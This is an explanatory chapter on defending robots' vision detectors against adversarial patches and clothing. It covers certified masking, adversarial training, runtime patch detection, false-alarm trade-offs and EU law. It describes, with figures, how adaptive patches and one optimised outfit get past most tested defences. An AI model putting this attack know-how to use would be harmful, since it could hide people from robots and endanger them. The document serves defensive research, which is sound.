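In their survey of certified defences, Xiang and colleagues estimate that the best-performing ones need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. With 10 lines in each direction and full-size images, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card and 117 on eight. Halving the image's width and height cut the time on eight cards to 40 milliseconds and barely changed the certified share for distant patches. A battery-powered warehouse robot would struggle to carry and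 power eight cards.

Slow perception also increases the distance a robot needs to stop. In the earlier example of a protective stop, the gap between the person and the arm closed at 2.6 metres per second. At that speed, the gap shrinks by 2 metres during a delay of 771 milliseconds, before the robot starts to react, and by about 10 centimetres during a delay of 40 milliseconds. PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker both suggest running the defence on only some of the images to save time. If the robot ran it on every tenth image at 30 images per second, it could wait a third of a second for the next protected image, and the gap would shrink by almost 90 centimetres.

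### One image and a whole manoeuvre

A certificate covers a single image, but a robot bases its decisions on many. For a protective stop, the robot may need only one correct detection while it still has room to brake. If each image independently had an 18% chance of being certified, the chance that at least one of ten images was certified would be $1-0.82^{10}$, or 86%.

Consecutive images are far from independent, however, so a person without a certificate in one image will probably lack one in the next. A real attacker is also more limited than the proof assumes, because a printed jacket keeps the same pattern throughout the approach, while the certificate permits a different one in every image. The chance of a correct stop could therefore be well above or well below 86%, and nobody can work it out from the single-image figure. Xiang and Mittal left the extension to video for future work.

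A robot arm handing over a tool needs more than one good image, because a single wrong command can start a dangerous movement. CertVLA certifies the commands, but a proof that the arm cannot hit anyone would also have to include the arm's motion and the person's position.

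## Training detectors on attacks

A masking defence works around a detector's weakness by running it on many masked copies of each image. Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness. Developers attack the detector during training and adjust its weights until it gives the right answer despite the attack. The finished detector runs at its normal speed. But adversarial training doesn't prove that the detector is robust, so its results are attack-tested, not certified, and a better attack could lower any of them.

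### A minimum over weights of a maximum over attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the detector's errors small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the errors small under the most damaging change an attacker may make:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a training image, $y$ for its correct labels and boxes, and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes $\delta$. The loss $L_d$ adds up the detector's labelling and box errors over all objects, so the attacker here wants to make it large.

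Suppose there are only two possible settings of the weights and two possible attacks. The first setting has a loss of 0.1 on the clean image, 0.2 under one attack and 3.0 under the other. The corresponding losses for the second setting are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary training picks the first setting because its loss on the clean image is lower. Adversarial training picks the second because its worst loss under attack is 0.6, compared with 3.0 for the first. Adversarial training usually increases the loss on clean images, as it does here.

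Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD adjusts the pixels in small steps, much as a patch attack does, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so ten steps raise the number of passes per weight update from one to eleven. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, put the full method's training time at 20 times that of ordinary training. They instead used FreeAT, in which a single backward pass supplies the adjustments for both the weights and the attack. FreeAT repeats each batch of images several times and goes through the whole collection fewer times, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

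### Why detectors lagged behind classifiers

A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, which can only get the label wrong. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow progress on defences to this complexity and the lack of common tests. Patches also multiply the computation needed for training, because an image may contain many objects and each needs its own patch position. One older method for classifiers tries $t$ positions at each of $k$ steps. According to *PBCAT*, using it with $n$ objects would take $n\times k\times(1+t)$ passes per update, or 550 for five people, ten steps and ten positions.

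Weak tests also made some early defences look better than they were. Li, Chen and Hu retested three robust detectors with the same limit on the attacker but smaller attack steps. One of them, AARD, had a published average precision of 41.5% under an attack on its labels. In the new test it scored 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% of a detector with no defence. (Average precision in this section uses the usual pass mark of 0.5 for box overlap unless stated otherwise.)

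The same study found that much of a detector's robustness depends on its backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with boxes marked around the objects. Earlier defences added attacks only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone that had also been trained on attacks in the first stage, and adjusted it ten times more slowly than the rest of the detector to preserve what it had learned.

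The undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 80.4% on clean VOC photographs and 0.1% under attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 58.5% and 19.0% with an ordinary backbone, and 69.7% and 32.2% with the hardened backbone. The researchers' explanation is that adversarial training needs a lot of data, and detection datasets, unlike classification datasets, don't have enough. However, their attacks made faint changes to every pixel in the image, which nobody can do with a sticker.

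### How PBCAT builds a training image

*PBCAT*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, extends this method to printable patterns. Li and Hu also worked on this paper. For about half of the objects in each training image, the program places a square patch at a random point inside the object's box. If the position were fixed, the detector could use the patch to locate the box.

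The square's side is about 28% of the box's diagonal. For a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, that is 63 pixels, so the square covers a fifth of the box. The program divides the square into 64 tiles and computes each tile's gradient, which measures how strongly a small change of colour there would affect the loss. It alters only the 32 tiles with the largest gradients, so the attack covers about a tenth of the box, in scattered pieces.

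The program also adds a faint change to the whole image:

$$\delta=\text{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\ x)+\delta_g$$

$M$ is the mask that selects the 32 tiles, $\delta_p$ is the patch, and $\delta_g$ is the faint change. In the main experiment, the patch could shift a colour value by up to 64 of 255 levels, and the faint change could shift it by up to 4.

The tiles are meant to teach the detector to recognise a person when part of the body gives misleading signals. The faint change covers the places the patch misses, so that the detector also learns to withstand patterns spread over a larger area. The researchers had tried larger patches for this, but training went badly, possibly because a large patch covers too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

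Each update takes one forward and backward pass, no matter how many objects the image contains. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the recipe that uses only faint changes.

### Accuracy before and after attack

The researchers trained the detectors on COCO's everyday photographs and tested them mainly on people. The first attack applied the patch method of Thys and colleagues to photographs of pedestrians. The other two, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, put clothing patterns on a computer-generated person in front of real backgrounds. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the outfit, while AdvCaT uses one that resembles ordinary camouflage. The attacker had full access to each defended detector.

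The comparison included ten defences that don't use adversarial training. SAC and Jedi look for the patch and remove it from the image, while FNC dampens unusually strong features inside the network. MTD and AdvOD are detectors trained on faint changes to the whole image. AdvOD is Li, Chen and Hu's detector with the hardened backbone. All figures are average precision.

| Detector | Pedestrians, clean | Rendered person, clean | Pedestrians, patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
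|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2% | 86.4% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 81.9% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 85.4% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 88.1% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| MTD | 92.3% | 89.4% | 54.6% | 1.4% | 34.5% |
| AdvOD | 95.9% | 92.5% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 92.5% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6% against either outfit. PBCAT scored roughly twice as high as AdvOD against AdvTexture, although its training images contained no clothing patterns. The PBCAT detector still scored 32 and 36 points lower against the outfits than with the same person in ordinary clothes, so a robot that relied on it to find people would remain easy to fool.

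The white-box test is fair for this kind of defence. PBCAT changes only the weights, so an attack can follow the gradient directly and doesn't need a way round a filter. But the researchers ran each attack with its original settings, and the case of AARD shows how much changing the step size can matter.

### What each part contributes

The researchers also trained versions of the detector without parts of the method. PBCAT follows most of AdvOD's training procedure, so AdvOD is a rough comparison for training on faint changes alone.

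| Attacks used in training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint changes only (AdvOD) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the tiles and faint changes | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Highest-gradient half and faint changes (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

A detector trained on square patches alone did slightly worse against patches than one with no defence. Adding square patches to training on faint changes helped against patches but seems to have hurt against clothing. Only the version with gradient-selected tiles improved on AdvOD in all three tests, so the choice of tiles accounts for most of PBCAT's advantage on clothing.

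The result is sensitive to the settings. The score against AdvTexture was 60.2% when the program kept half of the tiles, 19.0% when it kept 70%, and 43.7% when it kept 30%. The paper gives one figure per setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this variation. Two of its tables also print 63.3% where the main one has 60.2%. The team seems to have compared settings on the same three attacks it used for the main results, so some of PBCAT's lead may come from settings that happen to suit those attacks.

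### The price in clean accuracy

PBCAT lost only 0.8 points on clean photographs of pedestrians and gained 6.1 on clean renderings. But pedestrians who fill much of the picture are an easy test, and the paper gives no clean score for the 80 kinds of object in COCO. Li, Chen and Hu report clean COCO scores for the recipe that PBCAT builds on, which lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 62.2% to 49.3%. On small objects, under a stricter average over several overlap thresholds, the score fell from 24.3% to 15.0% without any attack, and to 5.6% with one. A distant person is a small object, so a robot with this detector might be better protected against a rare attacker but notice people later on an ordinary day.

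Some methods avoid this loss of accuracy on clean images. *KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of a trained detector and freezes one. The frozen copy processes the clean image, and the other learns to produce similar features and outputs from the attacked image, much like the retrained encoder for robot control models. With 200 training images, this raised Faster R-CNN's average precision on clean pedestrian photographs from 95.1% to 96.1%, while plain adversarial training lowered it to 84.0%. On photographs of shop products with printed patches, average precision under attack rose from 56.8% to 78.8%, though the test set had only 30 attacked images.

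But most of those patches were made before the defence. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues optimised new patches against the tuned detectors, the average number of steps to a successful attack rose only from 325 to 351 for Faster R-CNN and from 384 to 426 for DETR. An attacker who can examine the new weights therefore needs about a tenth more computing time. KDAT's accuracy figures describe protection against existing patches, so they are not comparable with PBCAT's, which come from attacks optimised from scratch on the hardened detector.

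### Does the robustness carry over?

A detector trained on attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. *IPG* (2025) warns that detectors trained on patches can remain vulnerable to patches with unfamiliar shapes and positions. *LipSSD* states that such training usually depends on a single attack goal, limit and loss function.

PBCAT's clothing results are good evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, at least for Faster R-CNN. The evidence from real clothing is more limited. The team ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial outfits and reports that it detected the people in most frames, but gives no count. The videos came from the inventors of the two clothing attacks, so nobody had optimised the outfits against PBCAT.

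The tests provide less evidence about larger patches, because the researchers varied patch size only in training. Doubling the side length of the training patches cut the score against the standard patch from 78.3% to 63.4%. The outfits cover most of the body, but a sheet of cardboard that hides half a person also removes information that no training can restore.

The method transfers to other types of detector unevenly, and each one needs its own training run.

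| Detector and training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, undefended | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, AdvOD | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, undefended | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, AdvOD | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

Against the patch, FCOS scored only four points higher with PBCAT than with no defence. AdvTexture remained very effective against DN-DETR, and AdvCaT against FCOS, so a detector that scored well against one outfit did not necessarily score well against the other. The team left out the YOLO family, which includes the card picker's detector, because no hardened backbones were available for those models.

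Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, hardened the YOLOv10 detector over several rounds. In each round they optimised patches against the current version of the detector, then trained it on them. Precision on images without patches stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 on the stricter measure. Plain grey squares, used as a control, lowered it to 0.52. In the simplest version of the experiment, with one new patch per round, optimised patches lowered it by another 0.10 on average across all generations of detector and patch. Detectors trained on the patches from every earlier round did better, but new patches still worked. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

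Their detector trained on a few finished patches. PBCAT instead computes new attacks as the weights change, which is closer to the inner maximum in the formula. That may explain why PBCAT looks stronger, though the two teams used different detectors and measures.

Training on more than one kind of attack makes detectors more robust. In tests by Winter and colleagues, which used whole-image attacks and no patches, YOLOv3 scored 53.5% against a strong mislabelling attack after training on a different attack, OSFD. When a quarter of the training images came from the mislabelling attack, the score rose to 64.8%, with almost no loss against OSFD. Training on the mislabelling attack alone gave a score of 49.4% against OSFD. The paper does not report new attacks optimised against the hardened weights, so an adaptive attacker would probably lower these scores. For patches, *Revisiting Adversarial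 Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a collection with 94 types of patch improved existing defences by about 15 points, but that adaptive attacks could still substantially bypass them.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, avoid having to choose training attacks by training their system only on clean images. For each camera frame, the system generates a new group of slightly different detectors, so an attacker cannot know which weights will process the patch. They report that it generalised better than the adversarially trained detectors they tested. On a small onboard computer, however, running ten detectors instead of one cut the speed from 66.9 images per second to 5.4. A faster mode runs a single detector and uses the group only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

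## Detecting a patch while the robot runs

A developer can also leave the detector's weights unchanged and add a program that searches every camera image for patches. When the program finds one, it can paint over the area before the detector processes the image, or raise an alarm that slows or stops the robot. This works even with a detector that somebody else trained. Unlike masking with a proof, it comes with no guarantee, and the program can mistake something harmless for a patch.

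### From the camera image to a black square

Many early patches looked like coloured static, with sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS), used those jumps to find them. Their program measures the jump at each pixel and scales it to a value $g$ between 0 and 1. It then selects the blocks of 15 by 15 pixels in which the average exceeds 0.1, and darkens each pixel $x$ in them:

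$$x'=x\,(1-\lambda g)$$

With $\lambda$ at 2.3, the strongest setting, a pixel with $g=0.1$ keeps 77% of its brightness, and a pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. The model then processes the altered image, and the robot keeps running without raising an alarm. On ImageNet photographs, a patch covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS raised it back to 70.9%. On images without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Naseer and colleagues did not test an object detector.

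*Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed rule with a network trained on patches. The network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and the program masks pixels that score above 0.5. Because this mask may have gaps, the program also covers every square of the permitted sizes that nearly matches it. With a tolerance of 10%, the final mask is certain to cover a patch of 100 by 100 pixels if the network misclassifies at most 1,000 pixels. The program blacks out the masked area and passes the image to the detector. Liu and colleagues note that the mask can also trigger an alert.

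On COCO photographs, a patch of that size cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 49.0% to 14.4%, and SAC restored it to 45.0%. SAC did not lower precision on clean images. NAPGuard, a later method designed for natural-looking patches such as a picture of a dog, draws a box around each suspected patch.

PAD, by Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, needs no examples of patches. It searches for areas that do not fit their surroundings, using two maps of the image. For the first, the program slides a window across the image and calculates the mutual information between the window $A$ and each neighbouring window $B$:

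$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the pixel values in $A$, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $B$. A patch should share little information with the scene around it. For the second map, the program recompresses the image and measures how much each area changes, since a pasted patch often differs in image quality from the rest.

PAD averages the maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated specks. A general-purpose segmentation model then outlines every region in the picture, and PAD blacks out each region that lies at least half inside the suspicious area. The printed formula for the first map gives high values to windows that share a lot of information with their neighbours, which contradicts the paper's explanation, so it is unclear why the method works as well as it does.

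Researchers continue to propose new cues. *AntiStyler* (2026) defends detectors by removing the "style" of a patch.

### Comparing frames, cameras and sensors

Other monitors check whether the detector's outputs are plausible, without analysing the pixels. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes several. One compares the boxes in successive frames and raises an alarm when an object flickers, since a real person does not vanish for a tenth of a second and come back. Another learns the usual size of boxes in each part of the picture and rejects a "person" of an impossible size.

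A monitor can also compare the detector's results on images from two cameras. If the detector finds a person in one image and not in the other, it has probably missed someone. With lidar, the monitor checks whether the laser points fit the shapes the vision model detects. A cluster of points where the model detects only empty floor means the model has missed something.

Erasing part of the image would not help with these alarms, because the monitor detects only that two answers disagree. The robot has to slow down, stop or rely on another sensor.

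A patch can evade each of these checks in some cases. If a person walks into view already wearing an effective pattern, the detector never draws a box around them, so there is no flicker to notice. Two cameras that run the same model may both miss the person, like the two safety channels described earlier. Lidar is a better check than a stereo camera, which a striped board can mislead. Ferreira and colleagues warn that attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors. They also cite an earlier comparison in which several monitors performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

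### The 2025 benchmark

Developers had tested their patch detectors on different patches, sizes and positions, so the published scores weren't comparable. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They made 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, and put each patch into 1,000 photographs. The attacker had full access to the object detector but, in the main test, took no account of the defence. Most of the patches hide people, and a few make the object detector report a person who isn't there.

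The researchers measured average precision for people, the attack's success rate, the computing time per image, and the overlap between the area a defence marked and the true patch. The table gives average precision for the undefended detectors and five of the defences. The last column shows the lowest score across all combinations of hiding attack and detector in the main comparison.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | No patch | With patch, average | With patch, lowest |
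|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 92.7% | 30.7% | not reported |
| NutNet | Fails to reconstruct unfamiliar areas | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Mismatch with surroundings | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Sharp jumps between pixels | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | Trained patch segmenter | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |

The top three methods score nearly the same on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result. The LGS row tests a modified version of the method. Zheng and colleagues erased the areas that LGS marked instead of darkening them, because they judged smoothing too weak for newer patches, most of which already have smooth colours.

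NAPGuard marked the patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which marked them with only average accuracy. Marking patches accurately is therefore weak evidence that the detector will find the person. The colour of the erased area mattered little, though black worked somewhat better than grey.

Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove. Against one with a dog pattern, SAC left average precision unchanged at 73.5%, and PAD raised it by about 10 points. Even without a defence, that patch did comparatively little damage. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and others, although researchers had blamed the difficulty on fine detail that blends into the background. They concluded that the trained defences had too few patches of this kind in their training data. Retraining SAC on the new collection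 raised its score against a rectangular cloak pattern from 4.2% to 71.3%, even though the collection's training images did not include that pattern.

The benchmark also included DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, which come with proofs. In a separate test with one patch, they scored between 68% and 72% on two detectors, while PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet, which have no proofs, scored between 84% and 88%.

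For the printed tests, the researchers used 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone. They varied the distance from 3 to 9 metres, the angle across a half-circle, and the light over five levels. An average of 18 frames per type is far too few to cover every combination. The patches did the most harm close to the camera, and the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. Both conditions are typical of someone walking up to a robot.

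PAD performed worse than many of the other defences in these tests. It found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches. Jing and colleagues had reported better results on 1,100 photographs of printed patches, but compared PAD only with SAC and one other method there. They had also warned that the difference in image quality between the patch and the scene becomes a weaker clue when one camera photographs both together.

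PAD is also far too slow to protect a moving robot. It takes about 30 seconds per image, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 48 metres in that time.

### When the software erases a person

If a patch finder misses a patch, the detector still receives the whole image and may find the person anyway. But if the finder mistakes a person's clothes for a patch and blacks out the person, no detector can find them. This can happen with no attacker nearby, and it can last as long as the clothes are in view.

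PAD's last step makes such an error severe, because it erases a whole region if half of it looks suspicious, and the segmentation model may outline a person as a single region. PAD lowered average precision by only 1.3 points on the benchmark's clean photographs, so the problem was hard to detect from that test.

SAC shows signs of the same weakness. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which Faster R-CNN detected a person in randomly patterned clothes with an average precision of 88.5% on its own and 48.5% with SAC in front of it. The paper does not explain the drop, but it is what one would expect if SAC mistook the clothes for a patch.

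Whether erasing helps overall depends on how common attacks are. Let $a$ be the share of approaches that involve a patch, $e$ the probability that the defence erases a person when there is no patch, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the probabilities that the robot misses an attacker's target without and with the defence. The defence reduces the total number of missed people only if

$$(1-a)\,e\;<\;a\,(m_0-m_1)$$

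Suppose one approach in 10,000 involves a patch that always works, and the defence removes every patch but erases one ordinary person in 1,000. Over 10,000 approaches, the defence would prevent one miss and cause ten. If one approach in ten involved a patch, the same defence would prevent nearly all the misses.

A robot can avoid most of this risk by running the detector on both the original and the edited image, and stopping if it finds a person in either. This doubles the detector's work and may cause more unnecessary stops. The method does not help with clothing that covers the body, because the pattern hides the person from the detector in the original image, and erasing the pattern leaves little more than a head and hands in the edited one. An alarm is more useful than an edited image in that case.

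### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, has to get past both it and the detector. In simplified form, the attacker looks for

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(D(x_p)))+\mu\,S(x_p)\big]$$

Here $x_p$ is a scene with the patch in it, $D$ is the program that edits the image, and $f$ and $L$ are the detector and the attacker's loss, as before. $S$ measures how suspicious the patch looks to the defence, and $\mu$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to $S$. Some steps in a defence, such as keeping only pixels above 0.5, provide no useful gradient for the optimisation, so the attacker replaces them with a smooth approximation when computing the adjustments.

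Adapting a patch to a defence can remove nearly all of the defence's benefit. In tests on a classifier, Naseer and colleagues found LGS the most resistant of the defences they compared. When Liu and colleagues put LGS in front of Faster R-CNN, the detector scored 35.2% against ordinary patches of 100 by 100 pixels but only 15.9% against adaptive ones, close to the 14.4% it scored with no defence. In the same test, the score with SAC fell only from 45.0% to 44.0%. Liu and colleagues had trained SAC's network on patches made to deceive it. With neither that training nor the step that completes the squares, the score was 18.7%.

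Zheng and colleagues judged SAC much less favourably, finding it easy to bypass. Their supplement explains that they reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers for SAC and four other defences, and designed their own for the rest. For NAPGuard they added the defence's output to the loss, and for LGS they rewarded smooth colours. The two results may differ because Liu and colleagues attacked with patches much like those in SAC's training images, while the benchmark used other kinds of patch.

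PAD's segmentation model gives the attacker no usable gradient, so Zheng and colleagues instead tested it with patches required to resemble their surroundings. PAD remained largely unaffected. This is encouraging, but the lack of a usable gradient does not mean that the weakness is gone. A detector deserves more confidence when the feature it looks for is also what makes the patch effective. Jedi, for instance, looks for areas with unpredictable pixel values, and patches lost much of their effect when the attacker made them more predictable.

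### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues first tested how patch size affects FNC, which limits unusually strong features inside the network, using patches optimised to beat it. FNC helped at the standard size, but when the patch was 1.5 times as wide, a detector with FNC did no better than one without. A board that large would be impractical to carry around, but clothes cover a similar area.

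The researchers designed a pattern for a shirt and trousers on a computer-generated person, seen from many angles against 376 backgrounds. They optimised it against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one with no defence, one with FNC, and one with adversarial training on faint changes. They shifted the pattern slightly in every round so it would work on people of different builds.

They then printed the pattern on cloth and had it tailored. Two actors turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no "person" box with confidence above 0.5 that overlapped the actor well enough. For comparison, the actors also wore clothes optimised against the undefended detector alone. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

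| Defence | Method | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint changes | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Finds unpredictable areas with sharp jumps | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Darkens sharp jumps | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | Finds and fills unpredictable areas | 78.9% | 87.5% |
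| APE | Finds and limits strong features | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Finds and erases patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Finds and erases patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Limits strong features | 95.3% | 98.4% |

SAC and NAPGuard did not change the attack success rate of any outfit, although NAPGuard was among the best defences in the benchmark. Adversarial training held the success rate to 5.5%, but it rose to 64.8% when the attacker took the training into account. The attack was also optimised against FNC but not against the other defences, so an attacker did not need to know about LGS or Jedi to get past them. But the attacker did know which detector was behind the defences, and a robot with an unfamiliar detector might be harder to fool.

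The defences worked best when the actor stood side-on, with less of the pattern in view. From the front, the outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. The printed test involved only two people, and its percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames. It also had no outfit with a random pattern for comparison. In the simulation, the undefended detector's average precision was 88.5% with random patterns and 0.03% with optimised ones. The nine defences did not include PAD.

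### False alarms and stopping distance

A patch detector that seems accurate on single images can still stop a robot far too often. At 30 frames per second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, it does so 108 times an hour, or about once every 33 seconds. Researchers often tune monitors much more loosely. One common measure that Ferreira and colleagues list is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of good ones. A detector at that setting rejects the other 5%, which would mean 5,400 false alarms an hour.

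The usual remedy is to stop only after several alarms in a row. Let $F$ be the number of frames per second, $p$ the share of frames with a false alarm, and $c$ the probability that one false alarm leads straight to another in the next frame. If the robot requires $k$ alarms in a row, the number of false stops per hour is

$$R_k=3600\,F\,p\,(1-c)\,c^{\,k-1}$$

If the frames are independent, $c$ equals $p$, and a small $k$ is enough. In practice the frames are related, because a striped jacket that causes one false alarm will probably cause another. The table compares independent frames with $c=0.9$. The added distance is calculated for a person and a robot arm approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second, as in the earlier protective stop example.

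| Alarms required | Added delay | Added distance | False stops, independent frames | False stops, $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 108 per hour | 11 per hour |
| 2 | 0.03 s | 9 cm | 1 in 9 hours | 10 per hour |
| 3 | 0.07 s | 17 cm | 1 in about a year | 9 per hour |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 78 cm | practically none | 4 per hour |
| 30 | 0.97 s | 2.5 m | practically none | 1 in 2 hours |

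In the earlier example, the sensor had to detect the person at least 1.57 metres away. Waiting for ten alarms raises that distance to 2.35 metres, and waiting for 30 raises it to about 4.1 metres. With related frames, the robot still makes a false stop every two hours even if it waits for 30 alarms.

The delay is longer still if the program misses a real patch in some frames. If it detects the patch in 70% of frames, independently each time, ten alarms in a row take an average of 115 frames, or nearly four seconds. The gap would shrink by about 10 metres in that time. A rule such as "seven alarms in the last ten frames" allows up to three misses, but it lets more false alarms through.

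A robot arm can avoid much of this trade-off by starting to brake at the first alarm and speeding up again if the next frames are clear. In the example, the arm is already slowing down when the tenth alarm arrives after 0.3 seconds. It then continues to a halt, and the required distance stays at 1.57 metres. Each false alarm causes a brief slowdown, which is usually less disruptive than a full stop and a restart.

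Slowing down or stopping is not safe for every machine. Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway, as can handing control to a human who has little time to react. They favour switching to a simpler controller that does not use the suspect camera, but acknowledge that this is hard to build when only a vision model can recognise what is ahead. They also note that most studies of monitors do not examine what the machine should do after the alarm is raised.

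## Laws and proposals for testing against attack

None of the defences tested so far stops every patch, so a buyer needs to know how well a particular robot resists patches. Two European laws require manufacturers to consider deliberate attacks. Neither law specifies a test or a pass mark, and most of the technical standards that could supply them are still drafts.

### The AI Act names adversarial examples

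The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as remote biometric identification, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their "use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Developers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

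A printed patch fits that description, even though the attacker never touches the robot or its network. A striped board in front of a stereo camera may not fit, because some of these cameras compute distance with an ordinary matching algorithm rather than an AI model. A patterned T-shirt that a worker happens to wear does not fit, because the worker is not attempting an attack. But the T-shirt would be covered by another paragraph of Article 15, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors that arise from their surroundings or from contact with people.

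Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical requirements. It requires "appropriate" resilience and tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Manufacturers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not mention accuracy under attack, so a manufacturer could apparently report only the accuracy measured without an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the legal gaps in these duties.

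### Why robots now fall under the Machinery Regulation

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also removed machinery, including industrial robots, from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this change frees machinery from the Act's technical obligations.

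Robot makers will get similar duties through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it, and these must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's standards to show that a robot complies.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including its duty on malicious attempts |
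| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Article 15 for sensitive uses such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Article 15 for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

For about a year and a half, then, robot makers will have a general duty to build control systems that withstand attacks, but no duty specific to AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the general duty. It requires control systems to withstand "intended and unintended external influences", where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. These influences include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

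This wording is in some ways broader than Article 15. It applies whether or not the robot uses AI, so it can cover the striped board, and "unintended" influences can cover the T-shirt. A separate requirement to protect software and data against corruption does not cover patches, because a patch corrupts neither.

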